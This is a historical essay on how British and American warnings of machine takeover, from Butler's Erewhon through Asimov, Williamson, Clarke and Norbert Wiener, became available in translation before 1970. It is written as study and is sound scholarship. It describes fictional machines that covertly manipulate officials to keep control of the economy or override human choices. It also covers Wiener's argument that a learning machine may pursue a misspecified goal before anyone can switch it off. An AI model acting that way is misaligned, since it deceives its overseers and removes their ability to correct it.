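# Anglophone Warnings of Machine Takeover Available in Translation Before 1970

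## What counts as a takeover warning and as being available abroad

Between 1872 and 1969, several British and American authors warned that machines might escape human control or come to rule over people. The warnings run from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, through science fiction and popular forecasts, to the work of three mathematicians. Norbert Wiener, who gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, discussed the danger in *Cybernetics*, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a journal article and *God & Golem, Inc.* Alan Turing followed a paper on machine intelligence with two radio talks on what intelligent machines might lead to. I. J. Good wrote essays on the "ultraintelligent machine", his term for one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. In the 1950s and 1960s, writers in Russian, Polish, German and Swedish published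 ideas that look much the same.

A foreign warning of machine takeover that resembles an English one may be a case of diffusion, in which the idea spread from one author to the other, directly or through intermediaries. It may instead be an anticipation, in which the foreign writer stated the warning before its best-known English version, or apparently without knowing that version. A historian cannot tell which from the two texts alone. To get further, the historian has to know exactly what the English author warned of and when a reader abroad could have obtained the passage.

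### Four kinds of warning

A takeover warning is any statement that machines may escape human control or come to dominate people, whether the author presents this as a danger or merely as a forecast. The term covers four distinct claims, illustrated with invented examples.

- A delegation warning is the claim that people will lose control by handing decisions to machines. "Ministers who let the computer draw up the budget each year will one day find that none of them knows how."
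- A wrong-purpose warning is the claim that a machine will carry out the purpose its makers gave it even when that is not what people wanted. "Tell the machine to end road accidents and it will close the roads."
- An outstripping warning is the claim that machines will become more intelligent than people and so gain the upper hand. "By the end of the century they will be cleverer than we are, and the cleverer party gives the orders."
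- The self-improvement argument is the claim that a machine able to design better machines would start a rapid rise in machine intelligence. "Once a machine designs its own successor, the successor will design the next one sooner, and within a few years no engineer will be able to follow the drawings."

These arguments rest on different premises. Delegation does not require an intelligent machine. An office can come to depend on a payroll calculator if nobody there can still work out the wages. A machine with the wrong purpose may cause harm by obeying perfectly. Machines could surpass people through decades of ordinary human engineering, without any machine designing anything. The self-improvement argument is about how fast machines improve, and it counts as a takeover warning only if the author also concludes that people could lose control.

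A writer who had read only a delegation warning had therefore not encountered the self-improvement argument. If that writer later published the self-improvement argument, it came from another text or from the writer's own thinking, and a historian who names the delegation text as the source is mistaken. Using the word "warning" for both arguments makes this mistake harder to notice. The distinction also matters for books that contain more than one kind of warning, because an abridged translation can keep the chapter on delegation and drop the page on outstripping.

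Sorting texts this way risks a mistake that the historian of ideas Quentin Skinner (1966) criticized in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, the habit of assuming that an author must have had a doctrine that can be extracted and restated more simply. He added that a writer's influence might just as well come from a chance remark, or from someone misunderstanding one. The labels therefore apply to passages rather than authors, and even a passing remark counts if a foreign reader could have come across it.

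### From the speaker to the foreign reader

A text counts as available to a foreign writer if it was in print in a language the writer read, in a form the writer could obtain, and with the warning passage included. A text may pass through five stages (spoken, printed, translated, obtainable and read), and the evidence differs at each stage.

Scripts, programme listings and recollections can establish the date of a talk, but until the talk is printed, it reaches only its audience and the people they tell. A typescript in an English college archive did not make a talk available to a reader in Warsaw.

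The first firm date for a warning is when it appeared in print, as shown by the title page, the journal issue or the deposit copy in a national library. The historian has to check the edition itself, because authors add and cut passages between editions and the warning may not have been in the first. Translations need the same check, since a catalogue entry normally gives the title, translator and year but not what the translator left out.

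A translation can exist without readers being able to get it. Print runs, library accession registers and censors' files, where they survive, help show whether they could. The usual translation statistics do not, because they count a vanity edition of 100 copies that no bookshop ever sold and a paperback bestseller of 100,000 copies as one item each, according to *data about translation flows* in the newsletter Translation Patterns. A text can also be available abroad without being translated. The Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev subscribed to the American journal *Science*, and until the Soviet Union joined the international copyright convention in 1973, Soviet agencies were free to copy foreign journals from cover to cover.

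The evidence for the last stage, reading, is citations, letters, diaries, loan slips and notes in margins. A citation with a page number, in a work of known date, is about the best evidence one can hope for. Even an author's own acknowledgement can mislead. Skinner notes that the author may have met the views through an intermediary, may want to boast of kinship with a more fashionable authority, or may name a harmless source to hide a dangerous one. The last is a real possibility for anyone who published under censorship.

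All this gives an earliest possible date, the first date on which a text could have influenced a particular writer by a particular route. Because the date depends on the route, one English article can have several such dates for the same foreign writer, one for the original, another for a review and a third for the translation.

### What a date can settle

A date can rule out a route of influence, but it can't prove influence. If a Polish author finished an essay in 1957 and an English book came out in Polish in 1960, the translation was not the source of the essay. Even Skinner, who distrusts nearly every other claim about influence, accepts this kind of refutation. His example is the discovery that the person supposedly influenced lived earlier than the person who supposedly influenced them.

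For the foreign work, the comparison has to use the last day on which the writer could still have changed the text. The date of the first draft is too early because authors revise, and the publication date is too late because the text was already fixed by then. Soviet and Polish books help here because their colophons usually give the day the manuscript went to the typesetter and the day the publisher released it for printing.

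Proof in the other direction is much harder to find. In Skinner's example, a historian finds Hobbes's most characteristic doctrines in Locke, then shows that Locke owned, read and discussed Hobbes's books. A sceptic can still reply that the likeness is accidental, or that a third author held the same views. Skinner concludes that such claims are never more than "a bet or guess". He has also suggested that a confident claim would require that the later writer knew the earlier one's work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have arrived at it independently. He admits that hardly anyone could meet the last condition. The psychologist B. F. Skinner set a similar test for literary borrowing in a passage that survives in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2025). One must find a similar passage in something the author could have read, and also show that the words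 were not probable for other reasons.

"Probable for other reasons" can be made a little more exact. How far a resemblance should raise the odds of borrowing depends on a ratio:

probability of the resemblance if the writer borrowed ÷ probability of the resemblance if the writer did not

If a borrower would certainly repeat an idea, and one in two writers on computers would have thought of it unaided, then the resemblance only doubles the odds of borrowing. It multiplies them by a hundred if one writer in a hundred would have thought of it. Nobody has measured these probabilities for takeover warnings, but the general idea that machines may become our masters is plainly closer to the common case. A shared example, odd term or error is much stronger evidence of borrowing than a shared theme. If a route of borrowing has been ruled out, its odds are zero, and no resemblance can raise them.

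Skinner argues that even word-for-word agreement would not show influence, since it would show adoption or paraphrase instead. This distinction matters when explaining how Hobbes shaped Locke's outlook. It matters less for diffusion, where the question is whether a foreign author took a warning from an English text, because paraphrasing the text is one way of doing that.

Exclusions also have weak points. Many scientists could read English without waiting for a translation, and others knew a book from reviews or the press. Around 1950 a Soviet critic named Agapov attacked cybernetics in print. According to Nautilus, he had not read the book that founded the field, and everything he knew of it came from the 23 January issue of *Time*, possibly in large part from the cover. A historian who dated his acquaintance with the subject from the Russian translation would place it far too late. Conversation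 is even harder to rule out, because there was so much of it and so little was written down. Cary (1958), in *La traduction dans le monde moderne*, reported that international organisations convened more than a thousand congresses, conferences and courses in 1954 alone, most of them with interpreters.

Ruling out borrowing from the English writer does not establish that the foreign writer was independent, because both may have drawn on an older source, such as a novel about rebellious machines that they had read in their youth.

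### An invented case

Hale, a physicist in London, gives a lecture containing an outstripping warning in March 1951. An English journal prints the lecture in June 1955, and a French magazine summarises it in September 1957. A German translation of Hale's collected essays appears in April 1961 without the chapter containing the warning, and a complete German edition follows in February 1964. Brandt, an engineer in Vienna, publishes an article with a very similar warning after returning the final proofs in August 1960. Brandt repeats the warning in a book whose proofs went back in May 1962.

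| Route from Hale to Brandt | Earliest possible date | Article, August 1960 | Book, May 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the lecture from someone present | March 1951 | open | open |
| English journal | June 1955 | open if Brandt read English | open if Brandt read English |
| French summary | September 1957 | open if Brandt saw the magazine | open if Brandt saw the magazine |
| Abridged German translation | none, as the passage is missing | excluded | excluded |
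| Complete German edition | February 1964 | excluded | excluded |

The year of the German translation, 1961, is not enough to show that Brandt's article was independent of Hale or that the book might owe something to Hale. The translation explains nothing in either text, and three other routes were open before the article went to press. If a 1958 letter turned up in which Brandt thanked a colleague for an offprint of Hale's lecture, it would establish access and make borrowing a good deal more likely, though Brandt may have been saying the same thing in lectures since 1949. If a dated lecture script from 1949 turned up as well, it would rule out Hale as the source of the warning itself.

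### Gaps in the translation records

The main international list of translated books is UNESCO's *Index translationum* (1932). It began as a quarterly under the League of Nations, stopped from April 1940 to December 1947, and resumed as an annual in 1948. It therefore covers none of the sixty years after 1872 and very little of the 1940s. The online database starts in 1979, and UN News explained in *UNESCO marks anniversary of translation index* (2007) that earlier entries are only in the printed volumes. National libraries and bibliographic centres send in details of translated books, but not of periodicals, articles, patents or brochures.

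That omission is the most damaging, because much of the English material consists of an article, a paper, radio talks and essays in collective volumes. If a magazine translated one chapter of a book, the Index would have no entry for it. The Index listed 27,617 translated works for 1956, but Cary judged published books to be a small part of all translation, because technical translators worked mostly on articles, patents and similar texts, and documentation centres passed on the results as typescript or microfilm, often confidentially. Some centres kept card indexes of such work. The British one, at the Association of Special Libraries and Information Bureaux, held about 200,000 references by the later 1960s, but they were to translations into English, so they don't help trace an English warning to Moscow.

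Coverage of books was uneven as well. The yearly totals in UNESCO's *Index Translationum (1950-1975)* show 26 contributing countries in 1948, 59 in 1960, 75 in 1961 and 63 in 1964, so a missing title may mean only that the country did not report that year. A book translated promptly into one language was also not necessarily translated into others. In the same magazine issue as Cary's article, Robert Collison noted that Alain Bombard's *Naufragé volontaire* had been translated into nine languages within a year, none of them Asian or East European.

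These faults tend to average out in large comparisons, but not in a study of a handful of titles. *Finding Translations* (Poupaud, Pym and Torres Simón, 2009) describes a search for translations from Korean published in the United States between 1950 and 1974. The printed Index gave 14 titles, but two were repeats, two were translations from Chinese and German, and one was a language textbook, which left nine. Wider searches, which also covered speeches, reports, and books published elsewhere but sold to American readers, eventually produced more than 120 confirmed translations and about 100 possible ones. Korea supplied no data for 1968, and each country decided for itself what a "book" was. An entry in the Index therefore has to be checked against the volume itself, and a missing entry supports only the conclusion "no translation found".

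National library catalogues fill some of the gaps but have others. Poupaud and colleagues mention French translations whose printers put a false foreign place of publication on the title page to avoid the censor. These books also avoided legal deposit, and so the national library did not list them. Some catalogue records, as Translation Patterns notes, omit the original language or the fact that the book is a translation. A search restricted to "translated from English" will miss those records, so it is safer to search for the author's name in every spelling that the other language allows.

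## Samuel Butler's Erewhon, science fiction and popular forecasts

Samuel Butler left England for New Zealand in 1859, farmed sheep there for several years and read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. The letter contains much of the argument he later put into *Erewhon*.

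Butler begins by observing that machines developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern in a fraction of the time that animals and plants needed for their own development. He suggests that usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things. People keep the machines that serve them and drop the others, so clocks may one day die out like the early reptiles and leave only watches. Each improvement also makes machines better able to regulate themselves and act unaided. Butler expects this ability to serve them as intellect has served people, until after some ages people find themselves the inferior race.

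Butler expects the machines' rule to be mild. He predicts that people will be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably live better as domestic animals than they do now. Machines will have every reason to treat people kindly because they will need them for food, repairs and the building of new machines. This dependence could end if machines developed reproductive organs. Butler considers that remote, but he notes that machines already help to make machines and that people have an interest in taking this further.

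Butler ends by demanding a war to the death against machines and the immediate destruction of every one. If readers reply that this is impossible, he writes, they prove that their servitude has already begun.

### The Book of the Machines

In his preface to the revised *Erewhon*, Butler called the letter the part of the novel he wrote first. He rewrote and enlarged it for a London paper in 1865, and again for the book, which came out anonymously in 1872. In *Erewhon, or Over the Range*, a traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country that has banned most machinery. Three chapters of the revised edition give the traveller's version of the treatise that led to the ban.

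The author of the treatise, an Erewhonian professor, argues more carefully than Cellarius had:

1. The earth was once a hot ball without any conscious life, and consciousness appeared on it all the same. The fact that machines have little or none today is therefore no guarantee for the future.
2. Conscious beings may have had twenty million years to develop, and machines have made their great strides in the last thousand. The professor fears no existing machine, only the rate of change.
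3. The line between living things and mechanisms is unclear. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the light, and one can describe this as purpose or as chemistry.
4. Machines already have a reproductive system in the sense that matters, because machines make other machines. That people have to help is no objection, since red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee.
5. People can't simply stop. Large populations live by machinery, and anyone who gives up the best machines loses to competitors who keep them. In this way "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master".

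The professor concludes that people should destroy the machines while they still can. A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are just limbs that people keep outside their bodies, as a spade lengthens the forearm, and that destroying them would be self-mutilation. The professor's side wins a civil war that kills half the population. The victors abolish everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settle on after a long dispute about a mangle used by washerwomen.

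Some reviewers read these chapters as a joke mocking Darwin, but Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition. His intention hardly matters here, because a foreign reader could take a serious warning from a satire.

Butler's main claim is an outstripping warning, though he writes about power, self-control and consciousness more than intelligence. The fifth step comes close to a delegation warning, but his people hand over their labour and livelihood, and only by extension their decisions. Neither the letter nor the novel contains a wrong-purpose warning, because nobody in them gives a machine a goal that turns out badly. The self-improvement argument is also missing. Butler describes machines making machines, but he never claims that a machine would design a better one, which would then design the next one faster.

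### Erewhon in other languages

German readers could learn of the ban and the reason for it almost at once, because the weekly Die Grenzboten reviewed the London edition at length in 1872 (*Ein neuer Capitän Gulliver*). Most of the review deals with the Erewhonian custom of punishing illness and treating crime as a disease. One sentence reports a sage's discovery that people would eventually invent conscious, living machines strong enough to enslave humanity completely. The reviewer leaves out the comparison of speeds, the clover and the problem of competition, so a German reader could have taken Butler's conclusion from this page but not his reasoning. The review does not name Butler, so a search under his name would miss it.

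The first German translation followed seven years later. Henry Festing Jones and A. T. Bartholomew list it in their 1921 catalogue, *The Samuel Butler Collection at Saint John's College, Cambridge*, as *Ergindwon*, an anagram of *nirgendwo* ("nowhere"). A new German version, which renamed the imaginary country Aipotu, appeared in Vienna in 1928 as *Jenseits der Berge*. Its colophon, quoted in an AbeBooks listing, calls it an authorised translation by Herberth E. Herlitschka from the eighteenth, revised edition.

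The French translation is the best documented. The novelist Valery Larbaud translated the book, and the Paris publisher of the *Nouvelle Revue française* brought it out in 1920. The national library's list, BnF's *Éditions de Erewhon*, has several records for that year, some marked as second or fourth edition. These labels don't show how many copies the publisher sold, but they suggest the book was not hard to find in Paris. Larbaud also promoted Butler in person, lecturing and reading from his translations at a bookshop in the rue de l'Odéon on 3 November 1920. The printed lecture, Larbaud's *Samuel Butler* (1920), lists *Erewhon* as published and announces four more of Butler's books.

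| Language | Date | Edition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (one-sentence summary) | 1872 | review in a weekly | Die Grenzboten |
| German | 1879 | *Ergindwon* | *The Samuel Butler Collection at Saint John's College, Cambridge* |
| French | 1920 | *Erewhon ou De l'autre côté des montagnes*, tr. Larbaud | BnF |
| German | 1928 | *Jenseits der Berge*, tr. Herlitschka | AbeBooks, quoting the colophon |
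| Japanese | 1935? | Iwanami, Tokyo | unconfirmed |
| Italian | 1965? | Adelphi, Milan | unconfirmed |
| Romanian | 1968 | *Erewhon*, tr. Eugen B. Marian | Author Wars' *Erewhon* entry, drawing on WorldCat |

A Dutch version may have appeared as early as 1873, and a Spanish one before 1970, but both remain unconfirmed.

The catalogue entries do not show whether these editions contain the machine chapters in full. Larbaud's translation has 32 preliminary pages and about 230 pages of text, against 324 pages of text in the London edition of 1913. Smaller type or cuts could explain the difference. Larbaud's corrected typescript and proofs went to St John's College, where a historian could compare them with the English. The Vienna edition has 335 pages, which is enough for the whole novel but does not prove that it is complete. For *Ergindwon*, someone would need to examine a copy. A German version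 without those chapters would still tell readers that a people had destroyed its machines, because the traveller learns this early on, when the police object to his watch.

### The idea travels into English

Larbaud's translation came out in 1920, the same year Karel Čapek published his play *R.U.R.* in Prague. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers from a synthetic living substance and sells them all over the world. Čapek called them robots, from *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour. People stop working and then stop having children. Governments arm the robots and use them as soldiers. Eventually the robots declare that they are stronger and more intelligent than people, and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

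Karel Čapek's R.U.R. warns mainly that machines will outstrip people, but much of it also concerns people's dependence on machines. Unlike the other works, it was translated into English rather than from it. The Theatre Guild staged Paul Selver's translation in New York in October 1922, and a London production followed in 1923. English-speaking audiences therefore got their best-known story of machine revolt, and the word "robot", from Czech. A Czech or Polish author of the 1950s whose robots resemble American ones had not necessarily read any American authors, because both may have drawn on Čapek.

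Čapek could have read Butler in German before he wrote *R.U.R.*, since he knew the language and the German translation, *Ergindwon*, had been in print for four decades. He also read French, but Larbaud's French translation appeared in the same year as *R.U.R.* and is at best a doubtful source. Very little in the play suggests Butler's influence, however, because Čapek's robots revolt and kill their makers, while Butler's machines take over by being useful.

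### Williamson, Asimov and Clarke

After 1945 American magazine fiction produced two more specific versions of the idea. In Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1949), which grew out of his story "With Folded Hands" (1947), identical black robots spread from planet to planet under a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." They follow it literally. Since almost anything a person does may cause harm, they take away dangerous tools, forbid risky research and fit houses with doors that only a humanoid can open. They give unhappy people a drug that removes their worries and much of their memory. Their inventor wanted to end war and gave them a purpose that sounded right. Because the humanoids carry out that purpose without rebelling or malfunctioning, the novel is a nearly pure example of a wrong-purpose warning.

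In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four great Machines run the world economy, and officials follow their advice because no human being can check the calculations. Small problems appear, such as a delayed canal and a surplus of steel. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing them on purpose, to ease their political opponents out of influential posts. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that it would be harmed if they lost control of the economy. The head of the world government objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never really had one, and she is pleased: "Only the Machines, from now on, are inevitable!" The story counts as a takeover warning even though Calvin approves of the outcome.

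In the story, Asimov explains that mathematicians calculated a robot brain, then used it to help them calculate a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps, until the result was beyond their understanding. This matters for later claims about influence because it put the idea of machines helping to build their own superiors into a popular book of 1950. It falls short of the self-improvement argument, since people remain in charge of the design work and Asimov does not say that the steps get faster.

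Arthur C. Clarke presented the warning that machines will outstrip humans as fact in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book of technological forecasts. Its chapter "The Obsolescence of Man" makes an evolutionary argument like Butler's. Clarke argues that tools turned ape-men into human beings and that the newest tool will succeed humanity, because technological evolution is so much faster than biological evolution. He writes that "the machine is going to take over," and in the chart at the end of the book he expects machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence in about 2080. He was not alarmed, because he thought higher intelligence would bring more cooperation.

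The likely dates of the main translations are these:

| Work | Language | Title | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Humanoids* | German | *Wing 4* | 1952 |
| *I, Robot* | German | *Ich, der Robot* | 1952 |
| *I, Robot* | Russian | *Ya, robot* | 1964 |
| *I, Robot* | French | *Les Robots* | 1967 |
| *Profiles of the Future* | German | *Im höchsten Grade phantastisch* | 1963 |
| *Profiles of the Future* | French | *Profil du futur* | 1964 |
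| *Profiles of the Future* | Russian | *Cherty budushchego* | 1966 |

These dates are provisional until someone checks the volumes. A Soviet editor could also have dropped Asimov's last story or softened Clarke's chapter. The two German books of 1952 were in the same series, edited by the philosopher Gotthard Günther. If that date is right, German readers could buy both a warning about giving machines the wrong purpose and a warning about delegating decisions to them eight years before Wiener's 1960 article.

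### The problem of a common older source

In the 1950s, a German engineer and an English mathematician each wrote that machines would one day be our masters. Both may have read *Erewhon*, which Turing names in one of his radio talks, or seen *R.U.R.* on stage. Either work may also have influenced Soviet and Polish fiction about disobedient machines.

If four in five writers on the future of machines already knew the idea of machine rule from novels, plays or magazines, finding it in one writer's work raises the odds that the writer borrowed it from a particular English text by at most a quarter. The four-in-five figure is hypothetical, but the true share among readers of German or French in the 1950s is very unlikely to have been small.

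A mistake about the mangle could reveal a German author's source. In the novel, the Erewhonians finally rule that the washerwomen's mangle is dangerous, and their ban on inventions from the previous 271 years just covers it. The review in Die Grenzboten gives the impression that they chose the limit to spare the mangle because it seemed indispensable. An author who praised the Erewhonians for sparing it would almost certainly have been relying on the review, directly or at second hand. A mention of the clover and the bumblebee would point to the novel itself or to someone who quoted it, since the review leaves them out.

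The idea that machines will rule was in print in German from 1872 and in French from 1920, and by the 1950s anyone who followed the theatre or read science fiction could have met it almost anywhere in Europe. A foreign text that contains only this idea therefore gives no reason to name the mathematicians Wiener, Turing or Good as its source. By 1952, stories about a machine that obeys its instructions too well and a chain of brains that each help to design the next were probably available in German too. A foreign text points to one of the three men only if it contains something the older stories lack, such as one of his own examples or phrases, or the claim that progress would speed up once machines designed machines.

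## Norbert Wiener's Cybernetics and The Human Use of Human Beings

During the Second World War Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the gunner has to aim where the plane will be when the shell arrives. Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow tried to design a machine that could predict this position from the plane's path so far. They also concluded that deliberate movement, in people as well as machines, depends on feedback, in which a control system measures the gap between what is happening and what should be happening and uses it to correct itself. People do this when they reach for a pencil, without thinking about each muscle.

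Wiener turned these ideas into a general science, which he presented in a technical book, *Cybernetics* (1948), and a popular one, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He later revised both in ways that affected the warnings, so the warnings in each translation depend on which English edition it follows.

### The automatic factory

Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, puts most of his social warnings into three pages at the end of the introduction. He begins with the new electronic computers, which can take input from a thermometer or a photoelectric cell as well as from numbers, and whose output can drive motors. If gauge readings of what the motors have done are fed back to it, a computer can act as the nervous system of a machine of almost any complexity. He concludes that a factory without workers would take about as much engineering effort as radar did during the war, and no new discovery.

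Wiener argues that automatic machines are slaves in the economic sense, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. The first industrial revolution devalued the human arm, since no labourer can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second will devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators may survive it, as skilled carpenters survived the first, but the average person will have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

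Wiener's answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling. He had tried to warn the American unions, and one or two senior officials listened with sympathy, but the warning went no further. He saw no point in suppressing the research, which would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. Some of his friends hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh what the new science was doing to concentrate power. Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

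In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener writes that automation makes the dominance of machines imagined by Samuel Butler an immediate problem and no longer a metaphor. A foreign reader who went no further than the introduction would therefore have met a takeover warning. The surrounding argument, however, is that owners gain power while everyone else loses a livelihood, and no machine in it acts against its owner's wishes. It comes close to a delegation warning, since routine decisions pass to machines, but Wiener's complaint is that people can no longer sell their judgement. He does not yet say that they lose control by giving up that judgement. A European author who cited *Cybernetics* for the idea that computers would one day run the state had either added several steps or found them elsewhere, possibly by following Wiener's reference to Butler.

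### A chess machine that does not learn

In a note at the end of the last chapter of *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener asks whether a chess-playing machine could be built, and whether the ability to play marks an essential difference between machines and minds. A machine that merely obeys the rules would be easy to build, and perfect play is beyond even the best human brain. He proposes a machine that plays at a level between these two.

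The designer gives every kind of position a score. Checkmating the opponent gets the highest and being checkmated the lowest, with gains and losses of pieces somewhere between. The machine tries out all its legal moves and all the replies to them. If it looks ahead one move for each side, the value V₁ of a move m is the lowest score s that any reply r can bring about:

V₁(m) = min over r of s(m, r)

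If it looks ahead two moves for each side, it assumes that after each reply it will make its own best next move, m′:

V₂(m) = min over r of [max over m′ of V₁(m′)]

The machine then plays the move with the highest value. Suppose the replies to one move lead to scores of 3 or −5, and the replies to another lead to 1 or 0. The machine chooses the second move, because the worst score there is 0.

Wiener expected the chess machine in the 1948 *Cybernetics* to beat careless players and lose to careful, proficient ones, which would make it about as good as most people. It never changed its scores, so it did not learn from its games, and Wiener did not present it as dangerous. His warnings about a chess machine that learns appear in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and in the chapter he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961.

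### The additions of 1961

The second edition reprints the 1948 text with corrections, a new preface and two more chapters. Wiener discusses a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, in one of the new chapters. The program rates a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, each multiplied by a weight. From time to time it stops playing and looks through the recorded games for the weights that best separate wins (counted as 1) from losses (counted as 0), then resumes play with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel fairly consistently.

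Wiener bases his warning on that result. People had often told him that learning machines were harmless because one could always turn them off. He replies that to turn a machine off in time, one has to know that the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee this knowledge, just as building the checkers program did not keep Samuel from losing to it. Computers also work so fast that the danger may arrive before anyone has thought it through.

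Wiener's example is nuclear war. A learning machine needs experience, but nobody can give it many nuclear wars to learn from, so it would have to learn from war games. Somebody has to define winning in those games, and if the definition differs from what people would actually want at the end of a war, the machine will pursue the definition. Wiener adds that nobody should expect a machine to share in the compromises that let people call destruction a victory.

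In these pages Wiener sets out in full the warning that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose, and gives a reason why people might fail to intervene. None of this was in the book before 1961. He had published much of the argument in a 1960 article, so foreign readers could have seen it earlier, but not in a translation of the first edition.

### The governing machine

Wiener (1950) uses chess to introduce politics in his popular book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, summarized here from the revised text of 1954. He describes a machine that keeps every game it has played on tape and searches those games for something useful. Such a machine would take on the quality of its opponents, and badly chosen opponents could ruin it, as bad riders ruin a horse.

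Wiener distinguishes preferences, which make some of a learning machine's behaviour likely but leave other behaviour possible, from constraints, which fix its behaviour permanently. If the designer does not build in the rules of chess as constraints, a machine that learns "may change without notice" into one that does a completely different job. He presents this as a point of design, but it is also a small example of a machine departing from its makers' intentions.

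Wiener takes chess seriously because the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards a machine that evaluates military situations. He then discusses a review of *Cybernetics* that Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would predict people's behaviour from economic and psychological data and make the state the best-informed player in every human contest. He thought this risked creating a world state far worse than Hobbes's Leviathan.

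Wiener quotes the review at length but argues that the machine itself is far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. He fears instead that a group of people will use such machines to control everyone else, or will govern by methods so narrow and indifferent that a machine might as well have devised them. He believed that planners in Washington and Moscow were already doing something like this by treating the Cold War as a game to be solved.

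Wiener is more cautious here than his reputation suggests. He says he is underlining Butler's warning, since Butler's machines also conquer by making use of people, but he tells the reader not to take Butler's foresight too seriously. He does not rule out future domination by machines, but writes that people are safe from it "so far" because machines cannot "yet" deal with the full range of human possibilities. A foreign author who predicted an independent machine government therefore went beyond the book.

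A reference to the governing machine is also weak evidence of English influence, because the idea appeared in French before Wiener presented it to American readers. A Paris author who used the phrase *machine à gouverner* in 1951 might never have read a book by Wiener. Outside France the phrase is stronger evidence, since Wiener left it in French in his English text and a translator may well have done the same.

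### The monkey's paw and the djinnee

Wiener complains at the end of the chapter that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", his term for the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He warns more generally that people without it will accept machines' decisions without asking what principles lie behind them, and he compares the result to two stories.

In W. W. Jacobs's tale *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a charm for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death in an industrial accident. Wiener uses the tale as a wrong-purpose warning about machines that can't learn. They do exactly what their instructions say, so people must examine those instructions before letting such a machine decide anything for them. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a bottle and releases an angry genie. This stands for machines that learn, which need not decide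 as people would have decided or in a way that people would accept. Wiener makes the delegation warning explicit when he says that handing one's responsibility to either kind of machine is throwing it to the winds. He extends both comparisons to armies and corporations that use people as cogs, which he also counts as machines.

Wiener changed some details when he retold the stories in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, and these changes could help identify a foreign author's source.

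| Detail | *The Human Use*, 1954 text | *Cybernetics*, 1961 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Sum the father wishes for | £100 | £200 |
| Machines that take orders literally | those that cannot learn | those that learn |
| Example of a badly chosen purpose | decisions in general | victory in a nuclear war |
| Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice | absent from the passage | told at length |

Jacobs's own figure is £200, so an author who tells the story with £100 and applies it to computers had almost certainly read *The Human Use* or another writer who had. The second row shows that by 1961 Wiener no longer treated literal-mindedness as a defect that learning would remove.

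### The editions of 1950 and 1954

The historian of science Steve J. Heims compares the 1950 and 1954 editions of *The Human Use of Human Beings* in his introduction to the 1989 reprint of the second. In 1950 Wiener wrote that he aimed to explain what machines could do in fields previously reserved for people, and to warn against "a purely selfish exploitation" of these possibilities. He called the book a protest against the inhuman use of human beings, and had in mind organisations in which all orders come from above and no information goes back up. In 1954 he arranged the book around a theme from physics, the replacement of certainty by probability. Heims finds the later version tidier and more philosophical, but misses the bluntness of the first. He attributes the change partly to the political climate of 1954, in which a publisher might well have preferred a different focus, and partly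 to Wiener being busy with other things.

The difference is clearest in the closing pages. In 1950 Wiener wrote that the FBI had become America's counterpart to the Soviet secret police, and he attacked teachers' loyalty oaths and congressional committees as a new inquisition. Little of this remains in the later edition beyond a one-sentence remark that Russia has had its Berias and America has its McCarthys. He also cut long passages on natural resources, medicine and synthetic foods, and added recent work by the British cyberneticists W. Ross Ashby and Grey Walter.

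His view of automation softened as well. In the 1954 text he still forecasts unemployment that will make the depression of the thirties look like "a pleasant joke", and allows that the new machines could destroy humanity if people use them unwisely. But he wrote that he was no longer as thoroughly pessimistic as he had been in 1950, having since attended two large meetings with business managers, many of whom seemed aware of the danger.

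The earliest translations can't contain anything Wiener wrote in 1954, so they can include the governing machine and the fairy tales only if the first edition did. It very probably did. When Wiener returned to the tales in 1961, he said he was repeating material from *The Human Use* and cited the 1950 edition. Authors sometimes cite a first edition out of habit, but in the revised text Wiener often introduces new material with a remark about what has happened since the first edition, and the pages on Dubarle, the paw and the djinnee contain no such remark. He did revise these pages at least slightly, because one sentence on game theory mentions developments of the 1950s. Checking a copy of the 1950 printing would settle the exact wording, including the hundred pounds.

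### Why the French had the popular book first

In the spring of 1947 Wiener went to a mathematical conference in Nancy, where a colleague from MIT introduced him to M. Freymann of the Paris publisher Hermann et Cie. Freymann asked him for a book on the new science. Wiener was especially pleased because Freymann was Mexican and much of the research had been done in Mexico, where Wiener also went on to write the book. On the same trip he spent three weeks in England and discussed the basic ideas with Alan Turing, so their later warnings are not entirely independent sources either.

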